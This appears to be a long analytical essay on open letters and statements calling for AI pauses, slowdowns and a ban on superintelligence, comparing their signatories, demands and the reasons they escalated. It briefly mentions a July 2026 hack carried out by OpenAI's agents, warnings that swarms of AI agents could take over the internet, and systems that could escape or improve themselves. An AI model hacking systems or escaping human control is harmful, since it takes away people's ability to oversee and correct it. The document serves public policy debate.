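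People who compile tables like this tend to pick interesting cases. The first fifty names under the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement are a somewhat fairer sample, though CAIS presumably listed its most impressive names first. According to the affiliations on that page, 20 of the fifty worked for companies developing AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The other 30 were mostly professors, along with a few politicians, climate experts and arms control specialists.

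Announcements by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and press reports confirm that five of the fifty signed in October 2025, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Ya-Qin Zhang, a dean at Tsinghua University, and FLI's newsletter lists Mostaque among the AI company executives who signed. So at least one of the 20 people from companies signed, and at least four of the 30 others.

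Four of the fifty, all from the company group, had not signed at the launch. Gizmodo named three of them, Altman, Amodei and Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The fourth is Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, since TIME reported that Gao was the only current OpenAI employee who had signed.

It is unclear whether the remaining 41 people signed, because the announcements and reports name only a few dozen signatories. (FLI's index of its letters shows 134,015 in total, while the statement's own page shows 71,390.) In principle, anywhere from 5% to 80% of the company group could have signed, and from 13% to 100% of the others. The true figure for the company group is probably near the bottom of its range, because FLI would surely have advertised a signature from someone like Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The figure for the professors is much harder to guess, because journalists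 look for chief executives who didn't sign, but not for assistant professors.

The fifty had split in a similar way over the pause letter. At least seven of them had signed it: Bengio, Russell, Mostaque, Barto, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, Pattie Maes of MIT and the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis. Mostaque was again the only one from a company.

At least seven of the fifty signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and they are seven different people. Amodei, Legg, Sutskever, Schulman and Zaremba come from the company group. CAIS listed the other two, Dawn Song and Anca Dragan, as Berkeley professors, but by 2026 they had senior jobs at Meta and Google.

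### The people who signed again

Bengio's reasons match the two conditions in the superintelligence statement quite closely. In the Future of Life Institute's press release, he said that the most advanced systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. He said scientists therefore had to work out how to design AI that was incapable of harming anyone, and the public needed a much stronger say. Harari thought that superintelligence would probably "break the very operating system of human civilization" and that people could get the benefits of AI from tools they could control.

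Russell is on all three of the earlier lists, but he did not regard the last statement as a ban, so it is not clear that he was asking for more than he had in March 2023.

Hinton's decision to sign the 2025 call is odder. In 2023 he thought a six-month pause was unrealistic because China would not stop, and that objection applies with more force to a worldwide prohibition that might last for decades. FLI's press release has no quotation from him that would explain his decision. He may have come to think the danger was closer, or he may have wanted to declare an aim without expecting governments to achieve it soon.

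Mowshowitz had also declined to sign the pause letter, but he signed the 2025 statement because he thought nobody should build superintelligence until the risk of everyone dying was very low. The Continuations blogger had held off on earlier appeals to pause AI too. His post *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* lists two preconditions for any good future, which are to avoid existential risk from superintelligence and to slow and reverse global warming. The six-month pause would have stopped work on the next ordinary model, while the prohibition, though it sounds more drastic, concerned a system that nobody had yet built.

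Many other signatories were new to these lists. Bannon, Beck, Rice, Mullen and Branson are not among the first fifty names on the extinction statement or the first 200 or so on the pause letter. "In the past, it's mostly been the nerds versus the nerds," Tegmark said in CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban, for now*. The report described the choice of Bannon and Beck as an attempt to appeal to President Trump's supporters. At least one signatory, Mark Beall, was responding to the earlier warnings. He wrote in the press release that when AI researchers warned of extinction and technology leaders built bunkers, "prudence demands we listen".

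### The executives who stayed away

Altman, Amodei, Suleyman and Musk had each signed one of the two 2023 statements, but none of them signed the 2025 statement. Harrison Dupré pointed out in *Steves Unite* that Musk's absence was a change from the pause letter. FLI still displayed remarks all four had made about AI alongside the new statement. Gizmodo considered this pointed and recalled that Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That remark is evidence of what Altman feared, but he could hold the same view and still think his company should build the technology.

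Absence from the list does not prove opposition to a ban, since some people may never have seen the statement or may have disliked only its wording. No report shows that anyone asked Gates, for example. FLI's announcements do not include Hassabis among the notable signatories, but the press reports that listed the absent executives did not name him either.

The chief executives of the major US developers had less of an excuse for not signing, because Tegmark told CBS News he had written to all of them. He had not expected them to sign. He said he sympathised with them because they were stuck in a "race to the bottom" and felt irresistible pressure not to let a rival overtake them. He wanted to stigmatise the race until the US government stepped in.

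Pressure from rivals is a charitable explanation and may be right about some of them, but it would not by itself stop an executive from supporting a ban that bound the rivals too. A refusal is easier to understand if the executive wanted to build superintelligence and thought his company could do it well. A ban would have outlawed what Altman's and Sutskever's companies existed to do. Altman had described OpenAI to the public as a "superintelligence research company", according to TIME, and Sutskever had left OpenAI to run a firm called Safe Superintelligence.

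Some employees of the AI companies signed. Gao was the only signatory from OpenAI at the launch, but by the end of October FLI listed researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Aguirre told TIME that others already shared the belief but did not feel free to say so. Nine months later, a great many employees publicly supported a milder demand.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US for a way to pace AI. It had 1,134 signatories that day (Stan, 2026) and now has 1,386. They include several of the people most responsible for building the technology: Amodei, Legg and Sutskever; Schulman, now the chief scientist of Thinking Machines; and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Meta's leaders had not signed the earlier extinction statement.

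AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worried that this automation might speed up progress so much that people could no longer understand or control the results. Society might then need "the option to buy time". But no company or country wanted to slow down alone, and the world lacked the means to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those technical and political means.

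They did not specify the tools, which would presumably include ways for one government to check what another's data centres were doing, and a procedure for deciding when to slow down and by how much. They also did not ask anyone to use the tools yet. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, wrote that people should build them "before we need them".

Many reporters missed that staff at AI companies had asked for a way to slow AI, rather than for a slowdown itself. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a story from CNN's news service, said that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up. Stan's headline described the request more accurately.

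The confusion is understandable because, as with the extinction statement, people with different plans had agreed to the same sentence, and some wanted more than it called for. Gao wrote in a comment on the site that the world was in a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down". Schulman wanted the companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Sutskever, who was more guarded, thought the effort would work only if it was international and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

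This statement demanded slightly more of its signatories because it asked the US government to act. But it left most of the work to that government, and a company that agreed to every word could keep training models at full speed.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

Six weeks later, in a 3,800-word essay published on 12 September, Amodei asked for an actual slowdown. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) described the essay as one of the most full-throated calls for urgent action by the head of a leading AI company. Amodei wrote that over the previous few months he had become convinced that investing in safety was not enough, and that companies also had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. He wanted independent auditors to check the companies' safety standards, and countries to cooperate on rules.

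*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. A few days before his essay, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both firms of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Amodei was already moving in this direction before Coxon resigned, having signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, so the essay was probably not just damage control.

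Altman, Musk and Hassabis quickly replied on social media that they agreed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss and Elon Musk back calls to put brakes on 'reckless'* (2026) described them as backing the appeal, but by Isaac's account they agreed only on the need for a slower pace, which does not commit them to Amodei's auditors or to any particular speed.

Musk is the hardest signatory to interpret. He signed the pause letter in March 2023 while, as CBS News noted, he was quietly founding an AI company to compete with the ones he wanted to pause. He did not sign the next two statements. In September 2026 he supported a slower pace while SpaceX, which he runs, was increasing its spending on AI. He may sincerely want everyone to slow down and also want to be ahead if they don't, but we can infer very little from his public support about what he would do.

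*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called it a rare moment for the major laboratories to agree on something so critical, and warned that other forces were still pushing for faster development. One obstacle was President Trump, who said at the time that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns. Both an international slowdown and the tools that the employees had asked for in July would need his government's support.

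### The Center for AI Safety and Team Human

The Center for AI Safety has also moved towards supporting a slowdown. In October 2025 its newsletter described the signatories of the superintelligence statement as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and presented the statement as building on the center's own earlier one. A year later the center was collecting signatures for a different demand.

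The Team Human campaign recruits supporters through popular online video makers, including the engineer Mark Rober, who has 83 million subscribers, and the science channel Kurzgesagt. They sign a two-sentence statement that AI is moving faster than people's ability to control it and that the signers want "a global slowdown through international agreements". CAIS promises to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

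The campaign's website, Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, has a fuller plan. Governments would track and guard specialised AI chips, and could restrict how and when companies built new systems. The United States, China and other major countries would agree to slow down together, and a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they did. Unlike the extinction statement, the new statement contains a policy, but the details are on the website, and people can sign the statement without agreeing to them.

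Its supporters have a wide range of motives. One video maker signed because of the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents. Another wanted to protect the environment and worried about critical thinking, and a third was concerned about misinformation. This range will bring in more signatures, but a lawmaker who receives them will not be able to tell how many came from people who fear losing control of AI.

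The site also makes the demand look more like a ban than it is. It says signers join the experts behind FLI's superintelligence statement, then cites the heads of "all four leading AI companies", who want a slowdown but have not asked for a ban. People who sign the two sentences are agreeing only with the company heads.

### What a slowdown would still allow

A slowdown would delay superintelligence but not stop companies from building it. If they were on track to build it in two years, an agreement between governments to halve the rate of progress would mean they built it in four. The 2025 statement calls instead for a ban with no set end date.

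| Demand | What would change if governments agreed | Whether companies could still build superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | They would develop tools for slowing AI, with no duty to use them | Yes, at any speed |
| Amodei's essay | Companies would improve their models more slowly and submit to audits | Yes, but later |
| Team Human | Countries would slow AI together and verify that others were doing so | Yes, unless the agreement also forbade it |
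| Superintelligence statement | Nobody could develop superintelligence | No, until both conditions were met |

In one respect, a slowdown would interfere with the companies more than a ban on superintelligence, because it would affect the models they are training now. The ban might not restrict anything for years if superintelligence is far off. But an executive who expects it soon, as Amodei and Altman do, would find the ban much more costly, because it would take away the product that investors are paying for.

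A prohibition also puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence, whereas under a slowdown companies may continue unless somebody shows that they are going too fast. How well a slowdown would protect people depends on whether safety research could catch up in the time gained. Amodei assumes in his essay that it could, but Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that a few extra years are not nearly enough.

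Still, the two groups need many of the same tools. Governments cannot slow AI development in other countries, or forbid part of it, without some way of knowing who has the chips and what they are doing with them. If the United States did what the 1,386 employees asked and the tools worked, it would remove one of the main practical objections to the ban that most of their employers' leaders declined to endorse.

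## How far the demands escalated and what drove the change

When we apply the five comparison questions to every demand in date order, the escalation looks less steady than it does in the headlines, which went from a pause to a warning of extinction to a ban.

| Demand | What it restricts | Who must act | How long | What ends it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter (March 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI companies, or governments if the companies delay | At least six months | Shared safety protocols or, in one passage, confidence that the effects will be positive | The companies at first, then governments |
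| Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay (March 2023) | All large training runs | Governments worldwide | Indefinitely | Not specified | Governments, by military strikes if necessary |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | Nothing | Not specified | – | – | – |
| PauseAI's treaty (from 2023) | Training of the most capable general-purpose systems | Governments together | No time limit | Knowing how to keep superintelligence under control | A permanent treaty body |
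| *A Narrow Path* (October 2024) | Superintelligence, and systems that could escape or improve themselves | Governments, first at home and then together | 20 years or more | A science of AI that is safe by design | National regulators, later international ones |
| The book and MIRI's draft treaty (2025) | Training above 10²⁴ operations, unmonitored groups of chips, some research | A coalition led by the United States and China | Perhaps decades | Agreement among alignment researchers | Inspectors, then sanctions, then force |
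| Red lines call (September 2025) | Certain uses and behaviours, not listed | Governments together, by the end of 2026 | Permanently | Nothing | National regulators, perhaps with an international inspectorate |
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | Not specified | Until both conditions are met | Scientific consensus and public buy-in | Not specified |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | Nothing yet | The US government, with others | – | – | Not specified |
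| Amodei's essay (September 2026) | The speed at which companies improve their models | Companies and governments | Not specified | Not specified | Independent auditors |
| Team Human (2026) | The speed of AI development | Governments together | Not specified | Not specified | A watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency |

Yudkowsky called for a worldwide, indefinite halt within a month of the pause letter, and nobody in the table has asked for much more since. But more well-known people became willing to sign demands close to his. Aguirre wrote in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (November 2023) that not building machines smarter than people probably sounded sane to most of the public but was "a rare position in the AI community". Two years later, Hinton and Bengio signed a call for roughly the same thing.

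### A harder verb and a narrower target

FLI's 2025 superintelligence statement called for a stronger restriction than its 2023 pause letter, but on a narrower range of systems. The six-month pause, which companies could have carried out themselves, became a prohibition with no end date, which would normally need a law. The target shrank from every model more powerful than GPT-4 to a kind of system that nobody had built. Complying with the letter on the day it came out would have forced several companies to postpone their next product, whereas on the day the statement came out they could probably have complied and continued most of their sales and training.

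Dean Ball, who opposed the statement, thought a real ban would reach further. In the debate hosted by Shapira, he guessed that a government would allow GPT-6, the successor to the newest model of the time, and then decide that GPT-7 was too frightening. Even if he was right, the companies would have had one more generation than the pause letter allowed, because the letter would have stopped the first model after GPT-4.

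Whether the 2025 statement is a stronger demand than the pause letter depends on when superintelligence is likely to arrive. Suppose scientists and the public would take 20 years to meet the statement's two conditions. Someone who expects superintelligence in three years should see a huge escalation, because the ban would delay it by 17 years and the pause would have delayed it by a few months at most. Someone who expects it in 30 years should see the ban as the milder demand, because it would delay nothing, whereas the pause would have interrupted useful work immediately.

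Mowshowitz places the 2025 statement "in between the previous two letters". He considers it more prescriptive than calling a risk a priority, but notes that it does not ask anyone to pause now or to stop building ordinary AI. He reads the signatories as wanting to forbid only actions with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence under conditions anything like today's. The Center for AI Safety similarly described its own one-sentence statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about the risk, the pause letter as a specific policy with a clear time frame, and the 2025 statement as a consensus that also called for action.

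Mowshowitz ranks the statements by what they would stop immediately. If we rank them by what they would ultimately prevent, the 2025 statement goes further than the other two. The pause letter's main demand would have allowed companies to resume the race to superintelligence after six months, and the extinction statement contained no demand that they stop. Mowshowitz also had a motive for stressing the difference, since he blames the pause letter for years of mockery.

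A ban on superintelligence may not stay narrow, because enforcing it means stopping whatever leads to superintelligence. Aguirre's 2023 essay cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. The limit in MIRI's draft treaty is a twentieth of that, so it would have forbidden GPT-4, which the pause letter did not restrict. Aguirre's later proposal, a cap of 10²⁷ operations, would have allowed models trained with 50 times as much computation as GPT-4. A person who signed the one-sentence 2025 statement could have had either plan for preventing superintelligence in mind, but only Aguirre's is narrower than the pause letter.

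The demands did not keep getting stronger after October 2025. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making the laboratories more open and spreading power among more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the call for a prohibition, was one of the proposal's six authors. The delay would be much longer than the six-month pause, but it would also have an end date.

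FLI itself still seemed open to measures short of a ban. When Anthropic urged companies in June 2026 to consider slowing down or pausing, Aguirre replied in Future of Life Institute's *Statement* (2026) that this "should give everyone hope", and offered to work with anyone who agreed.

### A danger that looked closer

AI improved a great deal between the two FLI statements. Tegmark told Ball that GPT-4 was 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 was 57% of the way, by a measure he had devised with Dan Hendrycks and others. OpenAI released the models about 29 months apart, so the score rose by roughly one point a month. At that rate, it would reach 100% in early 2029. This forecast is crude, since the last points might be much harder or easier to gain than the earlier ones. But a more careful forecast based on the same definition, which the Center for AI Safety mentioned in its newsletter, gave similar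 dates, with a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

The same newsletter reported a less alarming result. The center and the company Scale AI had tested whether AI agents could complete real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. The best agent completed 2.5% of them, though scores were rising. In October 2025, there was evidence both for and against the view that AI was close to replacing people.

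FLI's leaders may not have seen the danger as any closer in 2025 than they had in 2023. In September 2023, Tegmark told Albergotti that the forecasting site Metaculus predicted AGI for 2026, with superintelligence less than a year later. He also said that people running AI companies had stopped talking about decades and begun talking about "two years from now, one year from now". In October 2025, according to The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), he gave the range of opinion as two, five or ten years. Shapira introduced the November debate by citing a Metaculus estimate of 2033 for the first fully general AI.

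Metaculus has more than one question about AGI, and some define it much more strictly, so the two dates may come from different questions. They do not prove that forecasters had become more relaxed, and they certainly do not show the reverse. The shift in Tegmark's account, from decades to years, had already happened by September 2023, so it may explain why there were any letters at all, but it cannot explain why the second was so different from the first.

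A belief that disaster had come nearer also does not easily explain the change. People who held it should have wanted to stop the next model, or at least the one after it, but FLI chose a more distant target, superintelligence. Tegmark told Ball that he was worried regardless of whether superintelligence took three years or ten, because developers were closer to building it than to controlling it. In his view, this was already true when he organised the pause letter.

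### Requests that had failed

The failure of milder requests better explains the change, and FLI's leaders come close to giving that explanation themselves. A year after the pause letter, Aguirre wrote that the companies had shown "beyond all doubt" that they cared most about speed and competitive advantage. He concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside".

By then the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had turned to governments. Its September 2023 press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI*, called for registration of large concentrations of computing power, audits of powerful systems, and licences that required developers to prove their systems safe. Aguirre said that the steering wheel and brakes "don't even exist right now". He told Axios that the voluntary commitments the White House had obtained from companies that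 summer were "not nearly up to the task". He still had hopes for the British summit and for American legislation in 2024.

Most of those hopes were not met. Governor Newsom vetoed California's Senate Bill 1047 in September 2024, and Congress passed no general law on AI safety that year. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. In February, governments met in Paris for a successor to the British summit. The hosts called it an "action" summit rather than a "safety" one, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. A campaigner who had spent two years asking for licences and audits could reasonably have decided that modest demands were not working.

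Aguirre proposed the main elements of the 2025 demand before the veto, the revocation of Biden's executive order and the Paris summit, so those events could not have given him the idea. He published *Close the Gates* on 17 November 2023, about two weeks after the British summit and less than three weeks after Biden signed the order. This was perhaps the most successful month that supporters of AI regulation had yet had, but he still argued that nobody should build superhuman general-purpose AI: "Not now, perhaps not ever." He wanted an indefinite hard limit on the computation used to train any one system, and thought people could decide to go further only once they judged such systems safe, preferably with proof.

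Tegmark had expressed a similar idea by then. The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter* quotes him as wanting more powerful models "put on pause until they can meet agreed-upon safety standards". He still called it a pause but set no end date.

The pause request was ignored early enough to have influenced later demands, but this probably did not surprise its backers much. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development after experts warn* (Mollman, 2023) reported in March that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had declined to commit to a pause. Pichai called it a collective action problem and guessed that the organisers had meant to start a conversation. *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reported that Musk said in June he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to state his view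 for the record. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, wrote in September that he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and see how people responded. Tegmark also said he had not expected a pause. Backers who had not expected the request to succeed probably learned little from its failure.

Some milder requests were also succeeding by October 2025. On 29 September, Newsom signed a more modest bill, Senate Bill 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute called these requirements "landmark" in the same newsletter in which it celebrated the signatures on its call for a prohibition. A company can comply with the whole law and still build superintelligence, so a supporter of the ban could object that mild measures are too weak, but not that nobody will adopt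 them.

Demands did not always grow when earlier ones failed. After companies ignored the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety asked for less, and the later red lines call sought narrow prohibitions that rival governments might accept.

The setbacks of 2024 and 2025 probably had more to do with timing. When Albergotti asked Tegmark in September 2023 whether another letter was needed soon, he said that the ideas were already there and that politicians now had to act. Two years later, American politicians had mostly not acted, and FLI issued another letter. Tegmark has not given this as his reason, but it would explain why FLI put an idea its director had published in 2023 to the public in 2025.

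### Superintelligence as an announced goal

The Future of Life Institute gave another reason in the preamble to the superintelligence statement, writing that many leading AI companies had "the stated goal" of building superintelligence within the coming decade. Tegmark made the same point to The World, saying that he had known all the chief executives privately for years and that they usually told him superintelligence was more or less inevitable and "so dangerous that only I can do it safely". His account is the only source for these conversations.

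Connor Leahy, who had signed the pause letter, gave similar testimony to the Canadian committee that heard Krueger. Leahy said companies' research departments advertised superintelligence as their main goal and that their staff would "go to parties and brag" about building it.

The companies had already made this goal public in 2023. In May, Altman and two colleagues published a plan for an international agency under the title "Governance of superintelligence", so anyone at FLI who read the companies' publications could have known the goal before the proposed pause would have ended. Aguirre's essay of November 2023 described AGI or superintelligence as the explicit aim of several large companies, and noted that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had all been founded to develop AGI.

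By 2025 the word "superintelligence" was hard for the wider public to miss. Sutskever had put it in his company's name, Altman was using it to describe OpenAI, and Meta had opened a division called Superintelligence Labs. A call to ban superintelligence would have puzzled many people in March 2023, but by October 2025 campaigners could point to companies that were openly promoting it.

This explains why the target changed better than it explains why the demand hardened from a pause to a ban. FLI needed a new target anyway, because several companies had long since passed GPT-4 and asking them again to stop there would have made no sense. The companies themselves had supplied the term "superintelligence", and targeting it let FLI tell supporters that they could keep every product they already used.

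It is less certain what the companies meant by "superintelligence", and the goal they announced may fall well short of the statement's definition. Tegmark complained in the debate that Mark Zuckerberg talked about superintelligence as if it had something to do with Meta's glasses. Ball replied that Altman, who had talked about reaching superintelligence in a few thousand days, might be stretching the term too. If so, Tegmark could not dismiss such talk as hype and also treat the companies' announcements as evidence that superintelligence was near.

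### Books, campaigns and public opinion

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book five weeks before FLI's statement. The book can't have produced the statement's demand, though it may have persuaded some people to sign. Aguirre had set out early versions of the statement's two conditions earlier that year, and FLI's pollsters were already asking about a similar demand on 29 September, less than two weeks after the book was published. Soares signed the statement. According to Mowshowitz, he would have written a different one but wanted to avoid quarrelling with allies over small differences.

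ControlAI published its plan for a 20-year ban in October 2024, early enough to have influenced FLI's statement but 11 months after *Close the Gates*. Of the works on the list, only Yudkowsky's *TIME* essay could have given FLI's leaders the idea of an indefinite halt before Aguirre wrote his own version, and people at FLI had read plenty of Yudkowsky before 2023.

Americans already wanted AI to slow down in 2023, so the polls don't clearly show that the campaigns persuaded the wider public. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported a poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute in which 72% of voters preferred slowing AI development. The institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* described a second poll, of 1,118 voters in September 2023, in which 67% favoured restricting how powerful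 AI models could be. The institute was founded to press for such policies, and its choice of questions may have raised these figures. But *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), an academic survey, also found widespread support for slowing advanced AI in 2023, and found that people saw AI as more of a threat than they had in 2021.

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute reported that 64% of Americans wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so the drop from 72% to 64% isn't evidence that support fell, but the polls also show no sign that campaigners had won the public over in between.

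Public opinion on a ban may have changed. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reviewed about 28 surveys from that year and concluded that most people backed a pause on some AI development but not a ban on AI. It also found that fewer than 1% considered AI the most important political issue. In the 2025 poll, 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. That would ban only one kind of AI, so the same people would quite possibly have given both answers.

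The best way to detect persuasion is to ask the same question repeatedly. *Support for AI Development* (2024) asked Americans every week for 82 weeks how much they supported or opposed the development of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average never fell below the midpoint. Americans apparently like the idea of AI but want it to come slowly. FLI took a similar position in 2025 when it contrasted useful tools with superintelligence, so the campaigners seem to have moved towards the public at least as much as the public moved towards them.

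### New signatories and old opinions

The last possibility is that few people changed their minds, and the statements grew stronger because different people signed them. The lists of signatories support this: most of the executives who had signed the extinction statement did not sign the October 2025 statement, and many of the latter's prominent signatories, such as Bannon and Mullen, had signed neither of the 2023 texts.

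Some individuals did shift toward stronger demands. Hinton, who had dismissed the pause as unrealistic, signed the call for a prohibition two years later. Harari's language hardened a little. In September 2023 he wrote of AI's "enormous positive potential" and wanted governments to make sure it was developed safely. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 press release, he called superintelligence "completely unnecessary". But his earlier comments were about AI in general, so his opinion may not have changed.

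The same doubt applies to people who had turned down earlier appeals, such as Mowshowitz and the couple who wrote the Continuations post. They may have feared superintelligence all along and been waiting for an appeal that addressed it.

The new demand was also partly why the signatories changed. Once FLI had decided to ask for a prohibition, it was bound to lose executives like Altman and had to find famous names elsewhere. The new coalition allowed FLI to make a stronger demand without converting its old signatories, but this doesn't explain why FLI wanted to make one.

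The organisers' own views are the best evidence here, and they changed very little. Eight months after the pause letter, Aguirre wanted an indefinite limit. Tegmark was already recommending an "FDA for AI" in September 2023, and told Albergotti that such rules would lead to a pause on some of what the companies were doing. He recommended the same regulator when he defended the prohibition in November 2025.
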